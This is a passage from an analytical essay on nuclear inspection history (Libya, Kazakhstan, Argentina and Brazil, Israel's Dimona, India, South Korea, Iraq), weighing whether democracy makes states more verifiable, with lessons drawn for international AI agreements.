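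Libya kept buying centrifuges after the secret talks began, which suggests that a wish to end sanctions was not enough to make it give up its programme. It placed its largest order after September 2000, and parts began to arrive in bulk in December 2002. The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 and the interception of a large shipment that October better explain the timing of its decision. But fear of invasion cannot explain why Libya had begun to improve relations in 1999, when it handed over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland. Libya also had little to lose by giving up the programme, because it was weak. On balance, the evidence supports a combination of motives, as Jentleson and Whytock conclude.

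They treat regime type as a factor in whether such pressure works, but not the deciding one. Earlier studies of coercive diplomacy covered mostly undemocratic targets and found both successes and failures, including mixed results in six dealings with Saddam Hussein's Iraq in the 1990s. Libya had the same ruler throughout the years when pressure failed and when it finally worked.

### What inspectors saw in Libya

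Libya let inspectors search about 20 places for weapons work, including missile factories, explosives plants and universities where it had no legal duty to admit them. Kelley, one of the two weapons inspectors, recalls that junior officials could not approve a visit themselves but nearly always got an answer from their superiors within a day. Gaddafi's control of the state made access quick once he decided to allow it.

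The main exception to this openness was that Libya never handed over the political documents that the weapons inspectors asked for. Kelley thinks this was largely to protect officials from evidence of corruption. Such papers are colocated secrets, and Libya's refusal shows how easily an outsider could mistake a cover-up of corruption for a violation.

The inspectors had little independent information. They chose sites jointly with their hosts and travelled in government cars, so surprise visits were practically impossible. Kelley noticed that everything Libya declared was within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli, but had no evidence of sites elsewhere.

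The IAEA could check Libya's centrifuge purchases more thoroughly than work Libya had done alone, because foreign companies and governments had records that Libya could not alter. It interviewed members of Khan's network, examined payment and shipping documents, and traced suppliers in 13 countries, including several democracies.

The IAEA called a Libyan statement "consistent" if the available evidence supported it, and "not inconsistent" if nothing contradicted it but there was too little evidence to confirm it. It found Libya's account of its later centrifuge orders "consistent" and Libya's account of the programme as a whole "not inconsistent". It admitted that it could not fully reconstruct some parts of the programme.

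Accounts differ on how long Libya kept cooperating. Kelley says that cooperation "stopped quickly" after the United States and Britain declared themselves satisfied and sanctions ended. The IAEA said in 2008 that Libya was still giving it prompt access beyond what the law required. Both may be partly right, since Kelley was describing voluntary visits by weapons specialists, while the IAEA was also including its routine work. Libya was less honest about chemical weapons. After Gaddafi's fall in 2011, the new government declared chemical munitions that his government had hidden from a different group of inspectors.

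### Kazakhstan sends its weapons and uranium abroad

Kazakhstan inherited about 1,400 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. It had never decided to build nuclear weapons itself, and Moscow kept control over the use of the warheads. President Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had led the republic's Communist Party, brought Kazakhstan into the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons in February 1994. The last warheads left for Russia in April 1995.

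Nazarbayev's rule became more autocratic as the weapons left. In March 1995 he dissolved parliament and began to govern by decree. A referendum in April extended his term to 2000, and another in August approved a constitution that strengthened the presidency. Neither democratisation nor the prospect of it can therefore explain the decision to disarm. A new state had obvious reasons to seek foreign recognition and investment in exchange for weapons it could not use.

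Kelley points out that Kazakhstan's disarmament, unlike South Africa's or Libya's, had no systematic international verification. It was less necessary because the warheads went back to the country that had made them, which presumably knew how many there were.

The best documented part of the story is Project Sapphire, a secret US operation that removed highly enriched uranium from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, near Ust-Kamenogorsk. The uranium was left over from a Soviet programme to develop submarine fuel (National Security Archive, 2014). American cargo planes brought in a team in October 1994, and repackaging began on the 14th. Trucks left the plant at three o'clock one November morning (Kassenova, *Project Sapphire*, 2022). According to NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, 581 kilograms reached Tennessee, and Nazarbayev initiated the project with Russia's full knowledge.

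Kazakhstan was a willing host, but the team still removed more HEU than the plant had declared, according to Transitions Online's *The Changing Nuclear Threat*. The material's condition may help to explain the discrepancy. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *After Action Report* lists metal chunks, oxide pellets, alloy rods, contaminated graphite and production residues, totalling about 2,200 kilograms. Poor Soviet bookkeeping is a more likely explanation than deceit, since Kazakhstan was giving the uranium away. If inspectors had found the same surplus in a hostile state, many governments would have treated it as evidence of cheating.

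Transitions Online also reports that the team found empty canisters with addresses in Tehran. Kelley is wary of rumours that Iran wanted the uranium, noting that false claims about material buried in Iraqi graveyards came from a similar source.

In this case Kazakhstan secretly admitted a single foreign government, which a secretive regime can do without exposing itself to its own public. But Kazakhstan continued to cooperate. The IAEA opened a reserve of low-enriched uranium at the same plant in 2017, and RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that Kazakhstan has since offered to store Iran's enriched uranium there as part of a peace deal.

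### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil provide the best evidence that democracy helps. Both developed the ability to enrich uranium outside international safeguards, and each worried about what the other might do with it, but neither built a bomb. Civilian rule returned to Argentina in 1983 and to Brazil in 1985, and in 1991 the two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors visit the other's facilities, and the IAEA also does its own inspections.

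But cooperation between Argentina and Brazil began earlier. Bandarra (2025), in *“A verification cotton” between crystals*, traces proposals for verification back to 1967, when generals ruled both countries. Some were for occasional mutual inspections, and others for permanent bilateral or regional systems. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige* uses declassified documents to show that nuclear officials started the contacts, and diplomats and political leaders followed. The officials were exchanging technical information well before the military presidents Jorge Videla and João Figueiredo signed a cooperation agreement in 1980.

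Elections did not open the sensitive sites immediately either. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* notes that both new democracies, Argentina and Brazil, kept important parts of their programmes outside safeguards and preserved the option of "peaceful" nuclear explosives. In 1987 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, took his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, to see a previously secret enrichment plant. Brazil's President Fernando Collor did not publicly close a shaft that the armed forces had dug for a possible nuclear test until 1990, five years after military rule ended.

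Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* credits the return of democracy, and the warm relationship between Alfonsín and Sarney, with expanding the earlier contacts. Nuclear Engineering International gives more credit to experts from both countries, who met regularly and designed the mutual inspections that Collor and Argentina's Carlos Menem adopted. These explanations are compatible, because the experts could prepare a system but needed presidents willing to use it. Democracy probably made such presidents easier to find, though one pair of countries is too few to show how much it mattered.

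Brazil and Argentina, both democracies, also limited what outsiders could inspect. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018) explains that they objected to special inspections under a regional treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America because they thought the inspections could cause conflict. Another Nuclear Engineering International article says that neither country intended to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared activities. Libya, still under Gaddafi, had agreed to the protocol within days of its disarmament announcement. The same article argues that mutual inspection works because each country has a strong interest in catching a neighbour that cheats.

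### Which came first

| State | Democratisation | Inspection or removal | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1994 | 1991 to 1993 | Openness first, with democracy expected |
| Libya | None under Gaddafi | From December 2003 | Openness without democratisation |
| Kazakhstan | None | 1994 to 1995 | Openness while autocracy hardened |
| Argentina | 1983 | From 1991 | Democracy first, but contacts began earlier |
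| Brazil | 1985 | From 1991 | Democracy first, but contacts began earlier |

Democratisation came before inspection in two of the five cases, followed it in one and did not happen in the other two. As in the Soviet case, democratisation was not a precondition for openness. Each of the three governments that opened their programmes without first democratising had a more immediate reason, such as a fading military threat, fear of invasion or weapons it could not use.

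The comparison is much weaker evidence of how often autocracies will accept inspection, because all five governments had already decided not to have nuclear weapons. Suppose ten autocracies had weapons programmes. Three gave them up and invited inspectors, while seven kept them and refused inspection. A study of only those three would find that every autocracy accepted inspection. A study of only democracies that had chosen to disarm would be equally misleading.

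The inspectors' job was also different from what most AI agreements would require. South Africa wanted them to confirm that its programme was over, so it benefited from a thorough inspection. A state in an AI agreement would keep running valuable data centres and might still want to do what the agreement banned. Argentina and Brazil are a closer parallel, since both kept their enrichment technology and had to keep showing that they were not misusing it.

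Libya's later history may have made other rulers less willing to disarm. In March 2011, after an uprising against Gaddafi, the United Nations Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. An American-led coalition began air strikes two days later, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* (2013) argues that the intervention aimed mainly to overthrow him. Western governments said it was meant to protect civilians, but that would do little to reassure another dictator. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a way to prepare Libya for invasion.

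Kelley rejects the claim that Gaddafi's death proves cooperation with inspectors does not work, because Libya had drawings but no means of using them. The inspections are also hard to blame, since there is no sign that anything inspectors learned helped the coalition. The more reasonable lesson is that giving up a weapons programme does not protect a ruler from a later foreign-backed revolt. Verification cannot solve that problem, because it reassures other countries about the ruler's behaviour but gives the ruler no assurance about how they will behave. George W. Bush and Tony Blair, who made the 2003 deal, could not have bound their successors, and both had left office by 2011.

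## Israel and India: democracies that misled their partners

The governments in the last section had given up on the bomb before they opened their programmes to outsiders. Israel, by contrast, let American scientists tour its main nuclear site while it was secretly working towards a bomb. Israel was a democracy, as were India when it tested a nuclear device in 1974 and South Korea when its scientists secretly enriched uranium in 2000. If elections, parliaments and newspapers make a government's promises more reliable, the effect should be visible in these three cases.

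Israel and India never joined the NPT, so the disputed promises were those they had made to countries that helped or protected them. South Korea had joined, and it failed to report work that its safeguards agreement covered.

### The plant under Dimona

Israel began its nuclear project in the late 1950s, with French help, near the desert town of Dimona. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, but the plutonium stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. A reactor alone could be for research, but one with a large, hidden reprocessing plant is very hard to explain as anything but a weapons project.

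Israel had both. Cohen and Burr (2025) report in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* that very few people in either country knew the French deal included a six-storey underground reprocessing plant. Avner Cohen is a historian of Israel's nuclear programme, and William Burr works at the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents.

American officials discovered the reactor in late 1960. Burr and Cohen (2024) point out in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* that one intelligence report that December correctly stated that the project included a reprocessing plant. Yet in later estimates, American officials assumed that Israel had not yet decided to build such a plant, and nobody has explained what happened to the earlier finding. The officials were fairly confident that they would notice if Israel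 did decide to build one.

### How the visits worked

President Kennedy made a visit to Dimona a condition of normal relations with Israel. On 20 May 1961, two scientists from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, toured the unfinished site. Its director, Manes Pratt, told them the site would prepare Israel for nuclear power. The scientists reported that Israel had concealed nothing, and ten days after the tour Kennedy met Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion in New York.

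The second visit to Dimona, in September 1962, lasted about 40 minutes. According to Cohen and Burr in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, two AEC scientists had come to Israel to inspect a small American-supplied reactor at another site. Their host, the physicist Yuval Ne'eman, was driving them back from the Dead Sea when he said they were passing Dimona and could call on the director. The director was out, so his engineers showed them round. The scientists were unsure whether they were guests or inspectors, and they did not enter every building. The Israelis offered them a second look the next morning, but staying would have delayed them by four days. The CIA was dissatisfied, but American diplomats still told Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that the visit had confirmed Israel's account.

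Kennedy then asked for two visits a year. The State Department calculated that a research reactor would discharge its fuel about every two years, but a reactor making plutonium for weapons would do so about every six months, so an annual visit could miss a whole cycle. The National Security Archive (2019) published the letters in which Kennedy warned Ben-Gurion and his successor, Levi Eshkol, that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about Dimona. Eshkol replied about seven weeks later and accepted regular visits in principle, but he never agreed to two a year.

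Kennedy had also wanted a visit before the reactor started, because some parts would be inaccessible afterwards. The next team arrived in January 1964, and Israel told it that the reactor had started about three weeks earlier. The Israeli Atomic Energy Commission's own website now dates the start to July 1963.

Americans visited once a year from 1964 to 1969, bringing the total to eight visits, although Cohen and Burr have elsewhere counted nine. The table covers seven of them.

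| Visit | Conditions | What the visitors reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | Guided tour of an unfinished site | A peaceful project, with nothing concealed |
| September 1962 | About 40 minutes, on the way back from an outing | A research reactor |
| January 1964 | One day, about 11 hours | No reprocessing plant, and a bomb two or three years away if Israel decided to build one |
| January 1965 | One day, about 10 hours, cut short | No near-term possibility of a weapons programme |
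| 1966 | First visit after Israel's 1965 election | No weapons work, but a "bare possibility" of 3 kilograms of plutonium |
| April 1967 | Weeks after a warning about a hidden plant | No reprocessing plant built or under construction |
| July 1969 | Heavily restricted | A full examination was impossible |

Israel kept control of the 1965 visit. In October 1964 Eshkol asked to postpone it until after an election more than a year away, saying a leak might hurt him politically. American officials called this a pretext. They calculated that in two years without a visit the reactor could make 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. The State Department then requested at least two days on site, full access, the operating records, independent measurements and a check on where any plutonium had gone (Cohen and Burr, 2021, *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under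 the Americans’ Noses*). Eshkol refused, saying the Americans were guests and not inspectors, and Washington did not insist.

The hosts ended the tour in the late afternoon, before the team had seen inside every building, and declined to discuss Israel's purchases of uranium abroad. The team still thought it had seen enough to judge the site. The State Department was less sure and remained concerned that Israel might have concealed a decision to build weapons.

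In February 1967 several Israeli sources told the American embassy that Israel had finished, or nearly finished, a reprocessing plant at Dimona and could have a bomb within six to eight weeks. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the timetable but wanted the next inspection team to investigate. The scientists who went in April reported that no such plant existed, though it is not clear whether they had seen the warning. About a month later, with war approaching, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

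A clean report from a visit like this was weak evidence that Israel had no hidden plant. Suppose an official thought there was a 50 per cent chance that such a plant existed, and that a one-day guided tour had a 10 per cent chance of finding it if it did. After a clean visit, the official should still have put the chance at 47 per cent. Six clean visits would have lowered it only to 35 per cent, even if each had been an independent chance of discovery. The visits were not independent, because the hosts hid the same plant in much the same way every time, so the estimate should have fallen by less than that.

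### Documents and later testimony

American documents record the dates of the visits, the restrictions on them, Eshkol's refusal to agree to firm rules and what the visitors concluded, but the best written evidence of deception is Israeli. In September 1963 Eshkol told senior ministers he was afraid the visiting Americans would discover the reprocessing plant, then under construction. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020) adds that discovery would have exposed him as a liar to the American president.

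Much of the remaining evidence comes from people who spoke later. After the former Dimona worker Mordechai Vanunu described the site to a British newspaper in 1986, Francis Perrin, who had been France's high commissioner for atomic energy, confirmed that Dimona had been a weapons project from the start. The French journalist Pierre Péan dated the plant's completion to about 1965. Ne'eman told Cohen in the 1990s that the 1962 tour had been a trick to relieve American pressure. An American memorandum from 1962 supports his account of the day's events but cannot confirm the motive he gave.

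The most famous detail, a fake control room that showed visitors false readings, comes from the American journalist Seymour Hersh, who attributed it to anonymous Israelis in 1991. The story is plausible but much less certain than the existence of the plant, on which Vanunu, Perrin and Eshkol himself agree. Historians' accounts of the assembly of the first devices in 1967 depend mainly on participants, including Yitzhak Ya'akov, an army officer whom Cohen met in 1999.

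### Why Washington stopped looking

By 1969 American officials believed that Israel had nuclear weapons or was very close to having them. The American team that visited that July complained that the U.S. government would not support a real inspection, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006).

Meanwhile, officials in Washington were debating whether to delay Phantom fighter jets that Israel had bought. Burr and Cohen (2014) found that senior Pentagon officials wanted to press Israel hard. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, warned that not doing so would involve the United States in "a conspiracy with Israel". Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, thought it would serve American interests well enough if Israel at least kept its weapons secret. President Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage. He met Prime Minister Golda Meir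 alone on 26 September 1969, and historians have found no record of what they agreed. Later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test or declare a weapon, and that Nixon stopped pressing her.

In February 1970 Israel's ambassador told Kissinger that his country would not join the NPT. The White House then ended American visits to the Dimona reactor without informing lower-level officials, one of whom was still trying in June to schedule the next one. In 1975 the State Department helped keep Israel's secret by declining to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence agencies were convinced of it.

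In 1963 Kennedy threatened Israel with a large loss, the L in Wagman's formula, but by 1970 the threatened loss was close to zero. By then the United States had a different president and Israel had probably already built the nuclear weapons that the visits were supposed to prevent, but neither country's form of government had changed.

### Were these inspections at all?

Supporters of verification can fairly reply that a few guided visits by a friendly patron are a poor test of it. American officials knew this at the time. According to a 1963 memorandum in Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, the IAEA required at least two inspections a year for a reactor of Dimona's size, with far more complete controls than Israel would allow. Algie Wells of the AEC conceded in advance that the visits could not rule out military use without the records needed to account for nuclear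 material. The 1964 team suggested sending two groups at once, but admitted that even this would not prove Dimona was peaceful.

This reply is right about what the visits could detect. Inspectors who could count and measure the fuel might not have needed to find the underground plant. Pratt told the 1965 team that the spent fuel would probably go back to France, but Israel was going to reprocess it at Dimona about every six months. An inspector who checked the fuel against the operating records would have had a good chance of noticing that some was missing.

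However, the visits were weak, partly because Israel insisted on it. Its elected government refused intrusive inspection on grounds of sovereignty, much as the Soviet government was refusing it on grounds of espionage. Israel's reasons had little to do with its form of government. Ben-Gurion told Kennedy that an Arab victory could bring another Holocaust, and Israeli leaders regarded Dimona as insurance against that. Eshkol also opposed telling Nasser about the reassuring reports, because he wanted Egypt to remain unsure whether Israel was building a bomb. A state that benefits from its rival's uncertainty has a reason to refuse good verification even when the results would be favourable.

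### CIRUS and the meaning of "peaceful"

India's government kept its test preparations secret, but its quarrel with its suppliers was mostly about what it had promised. In 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, and the United States sold India the heavy water it needed to sustain a chain reaction. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up at Trombay, near Bombay, in 1960. India promised Canada to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and the American contract for the heavy water had a similar condition. The IAEA did not yet exist when these agreements were made, and neither supplier obtained regular inspections. India made no secret of the reprocessing plant it opened at Trombay in the mid-1960s.

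On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, meaning one intended for work such as mining or moving earth.

Indian officials could make a reasonable legal case. The 1956 agreement did not mention explosions, and both the United States and the Soviet Union had programmes to develop them for engineering. The NPT, which India had refused to sign, banned countries without nuclear weapons from making "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. This wording suggests that a promise of peaceful use might not have been enough to prevent them from making such devices.

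The case against India is that a device for digging a canal works the same way as a bomb, so a country that can make one can make the other. India also knew that its suppliers rejected its reading, because the United States told it so in 1970 and Pierre Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, gave a similar warning in 1971. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, would not accept Trudeau's interpretation. Raja Ramanna, one of the physicists who led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

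India had therefore exploited a vague promise in a way it knew the other parties opposed, but it did not deceive inspectors, because CIRUS had none. Safeguards on the reactor could have shown how much plutonium India was making there and where it went, but they could not have settled whether an explosion counted as peaceful. An AI agreement that banned "dangerous" training without defining the term would invite the same dispute, whatever kinds of government signed it.

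Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976, leaving Indian engineers to finish a half-built power reactor in Rajasthan on their own. The United States reacted more mildly and kept supplying fuel for another Indian power station for several years.

The main consequence was a new set of rules for everyone. In 1975 seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports, and these meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978, required buyers to promise explicitly not to use the exports for any nuclear explosive, which closed the gap that India had used. In 1992 the members also began requiring international safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. India would not accept that condition, so it was largely cut off from nuclear trade until the group exempted it in 2008, at American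 urging.

### South Korea's laser experiments

In early 2000 scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a state laboratory, used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium to an average of about 10 per cent and a maximum of 77 per cent. South Korea should have reported the work to the IAEA but did so only in August 2004, when its first declaration under the Additional Protocol was due. The protocol had taken effect that February and required a much fuller account of the country's nuclear research. The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The IAEA also found that Korean scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982.

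The quantities had no military value. At 10 per cent enrichment, 0.2 grams of uranium contains 0.02 grams of uranium-235. The IAEA associates 25 kilograms with one bomb, which is more than a million times as much. The experiments mattered because they gave the scientists experience with a technique that is useful for weapons and easy to hide.

South Korea also allows a comparison within one country. Its scientists did an undeclared plutonium experiment in 1982, under a military-backed dictator, and undeclared enrichment in 2000, under an elected president. Both became public in 2004, when the country had to prepare a fuller declaration. The plutonium experiment had stayed secret for 22 years and the enrichment for only four, but this is weak evidence that democracy exposes such work sooner, because the new duty to declare brought the enrichment to light, not a journalist or an opposition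 politician. Democracy may have helped indirectly, if it made the government more willing to confess and to accept the protocol that required the declaration, but Gaddafi's Libya had agreed to the same protocol a few months earlier.

### How elected governments kept their secrets

Israel kept most of its democratic institutions out of its nuclear programme, which reduced the risk of leaks that large secret projects are supposed to face in a democracy. Cohen (2019), in *Israel’s NC3 Profile*, writes that Ben-Gurion bypassed the generals, almost all of the cabinet, parliamentary oversight and ordinary budget procedures. Most of the early money came from private fundraising outside the state budget. In 1962 Ben-Gurion did let a small group of political leaders debate behind closed doors whether nuclear weapons should replace conventional forces as the basis of Israel's defence. In 1966 Eshkol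 reorganised the programme under one director, who publicly ran the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission and secretly ran a second agency in charge of the weapons.

A military censor could stop Israeli newspapers from printing what they learned, and this lasted long after the 1960s. In April 1994 the censor banned an entire research article by Cohen, as the National Security Archive's *About 'Israel and the Bomb'* recounts. Parliament now has some oversight, but The Jerusalem Post's *Israel nuclear program has less oversight than other democracies* reports that an unnamed subcommittee carries it out.

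Israeli voters have not seemed to mind the secrecy. *Nuclear Legislation for Israel* (Cohen, 2009) describes the policy of neither confirming nor denying the weapons as the country's most popular national security policy. If most citizens think a secret protects them, a politician gains little by exposing it. Elections even helped Eshkol resist inspection, since he gave one as his reason for postponing the 1965 visit.

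India had no such system of censorship in 1974. Indira Gandhi kept the decision to herself and a few advisers, and a team of about 75 scientists and engineers prepared the test. Her defence minister learned of the test only afterwards. Indian politicians had argued openly about nuclear weapons since China's first test in 1964, and the press was free to debate whether India should have the bomb, but it did not discover that the government was about to explode one. The test was very popular.

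A small team is easier to keep quiet than a large one, though, and a hidden AI project might need many more people than the Indian test did. Dimona is the more worrying precedent. It was a big construction project involving two countries, and in 1967 some Israelis told the American embassy about the plant, but the next team of visitors still reported that no such plant existed.

### Shorter secrets and lighter punishment

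These three cases cannot show whether democracies cheat less often than autocracies, because all three involve broken or disputed promises. Statistical studies of many countries are better suited to that question.

The cases count against the idea that democracies cannot keep secrets for long. The public did not get a detailed account of Israel's reprocessing plant until 1986, more than 20 years after construction began. Libya hid its violations from the IAEA for about as long.

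It is harder to say whether democracies are treated more leniently. Israel received its jets and an American promise of silence. In November 2004 the IAEA's board expressed serious concern about South Korea's nuclear experiments but did not report the country to the UN Security Council, although it later reported Iran. Iran's undeclared programme was much bigger, so the difference in treatment need not reflect regime type. Egypt is a closer match for South Korea. In 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt, an autocracy on good terms with the United States, had also failed to declare small nuclear experiments, and the board was just as lenient.

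India was the least aligned with Washington of the three democracies, and it lost the most. It was also the only one that carried out a nuclear explosion, which other governments could not ignore. Friendship with the United States and the visibility of the offence explain these outcomes better than regime type does. A government that enforces an agreement by threatening punishment should therefore expect its allies to be the hardest to punish.

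## Iraq and Iran: inspections that did not settle the dispute

Inspectors had more access in Iraq and Iran than American scientists had at Dimona, which they toured about once a year on terms that Israel set. In Iraq after 1991, inspectors had the right to enter any building and destroy banned weapons on the spot. In Iran after 2015, they had daily access to the main enrichment plant. The United States still went to war with both countries. When it invaded Iraq, Iraq no longer had the weapons that American leaders gave as their reason for invading. Iran had kept to its agreed limits until more than a year after the United States abandoned the agreement.

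### What Iraq destroyed and could not prove

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Severe economic sanctions would stay in place until Iraq had disarmed.

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, about 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. The IAEA removed Iraq's highly enriched uranium and demolished Al-Atheer, where Iraqi scientists had worked on a bomb. In *Disarming Iraq*, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, credits the inspectors with eliminating most of Iraq's banned capabilities even without its full cooperation.

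But Iraq had also destroyed weapons on its own. In 1991 Saddam Hussein ordered officials to secretly get rid of undeclared weapons and many of the records. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on the failure to coerce Iraq, reconstructs his reasons from recordings of his meetings, which American and allied forces captured in 2003. His son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, had advised declaring only what inspectors already knew. Saddam's advisers expected a short inspection followed by an end to sanctions, and feared that fuller disclosure would give the United States a pretext to attack. At one centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building, removed the topsoil and built a replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium.

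Like South Africa, Iraq then had to prove without the relevant documents that it had destroyed weapons. But unlike South Africa, which had volunteered its confession, Iraq usually confessed when inspectors confronted it with evidence. Some gaps in its account were large. Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an air force document that inspectors saw in 1998 listed 13,000. Inspectors could not tell from the surviving records whether somebody had miscounted or the other 6,500 bombs might still exist.

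### Hussein Kamel's defection

In a recording from May 1995, Kamel advises Saddam to admit some biological work but conceal that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. That August, after a family dispute, he fled to Jordan and told the inspectors about the biological weapons. He also described a crash programme, begun after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, to build a nuclear bomb within six months.

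Saddam's officials listed everything Kamel knew and declared it all. To make it look as though Kamel had been hiding the evidence, they drove boxes of documents and centrifuge parts to his chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment ended in 1995.

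At the time, the new disclosures made Iraq look worse. It had lied for four years and stopped only because Kamel happened to defect, so American analysts had good reason to wonder what else it was hiding. Vice President Dick Cheney later cited the episode as evidence that defectors often reveal more than inspectors. But Kamel had also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, and that part of his testimony did not become public until shortly before the 2003 invasion.

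### Palaces and bodyguards

From 1996 UNSCOM investigated how Iraq had hidden its weapons, which led it to the people who protected Saddam. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping him safe. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. Inspectors who learned how the office or the palaces were organised would also have learned how to reach him.

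The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argued in 2018 that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s mainly to protect these security arrangements. Coe and Vaynman, who build on Koblentz's evidence, treat this as a severe case of the trade-off between transparency and security. They report that almost every visit Iraq blocked was to a palace, the Special Security Office or a similar site. In the captured recordings, officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

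Saddam had good reason to fear that inspections would help his enemies. The United States was secretly supporting his opponents, and in June 1996, while UNSCOM was trying to enter sites used by his guards, Iraqi agents broke up a CIA-backed coup plot. The CIA had also placed its own people in inspection teams, and Coe and Vaynman cite reports that it used visits to coordinate with plotters. By early 1998 Iraq knew that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed targets that included buildings belonging to Saddam's security forces. The next month, American officials acknowledged that they had collected intelligence on Iraq through UNSCOM.

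The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, stressed a different motive. It concluded that Saddam had wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Saddam said something similar to an FBI interrogator in 2004, so the idea has some support. But this motive does not explain why the obstruction was concentrated at places connected with his safety, or why he kept insisting in public that he had disarmed. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence for it in the recordings.

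The chapter puts more weight on sanctions. Saddam's advisers spent years discussing how to get them lifted and gradually concluded that nothing would work. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He ended cooperation in August 1998, and in October Congress made his overthrow official American policy.

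The two explanations complement each other. Fear for his safety explains which sites Saddam closed to inspectors, and the lack of any reward explains why he eventually gave up on inspection altogether.

### How Washington read the refusals

Senior American officials generally took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might be protecting himself, but this made little difference. By 2002, according to Coe and Vaynman, the intelligence agencies' belief that Iraq still had weapons programmes rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq had previously hidden its work so well, analysts did not expect to find direct evidence and were not reassured by its absence.

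If Koblentz is right, the refusals were weak evidence that Saddam had banned weapons. Suppose he would have blocked a palace visit 90 per cent of the time if he had them and 80 per cent of the time if he did not, since he feared assassination either way. A refusal should then have raised an analyst's estimate that he had them from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. An analyst who thought a disarmed ruler would have no reason to refuse would have raised the estimate much further.

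Saddam's own colleagues may have been unsure too. In a 1998 recording, he tells them he is afraid they might think Iraq still has hidden weapons, and assures them, "We have nothing; not even one screw." If he had to reassure his inner circle, foreign governments' doubts are not surprising.

### What the inspectors had concluded by March 2003

Saddam, under threat of invasion, allowed inspectors to return in November 2002. The IAEA came back along with UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and within a week inspectors had entered a palace in Baghdad.

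On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, was more cautious about chemical and biological weapons. His teams had found no stockpiles and were watching Iraq destroy missiles that slightly exceeded the permitted range. But many old questions remained open, and he expected the main ones to take months to resolve, even with active Iraqi cooperation.

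Inspectors could also visit sites to check intelligence that looked convincing in satellite images. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council images of what he called decontamination trucks at a suspected chemical weapons site. The Arms Control Association notes that the vehicles were probably water trucks, which inspectors had already seen up close.

With more time, money and access, the Iraq Survey Group later reached essentially the same result as the inspectors and found no stockpiles. It also judged that Saddam had hoped to resume some programmes once sanctions ended. The inspectors' findings were correct, but they could not have ruled out that Iraq would do so.

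Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq could have avoided the war if full inspection had not endangered Saddam. That seems doubtful for 2003, because Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told a colleague in July 2002 that President George W. Bush had already made up his mind. A final report from Blix might have made the war harder to justify, but the invasion began less than two weeks after he asked for months more.

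### Autocracy, personal rule or a declared enemy

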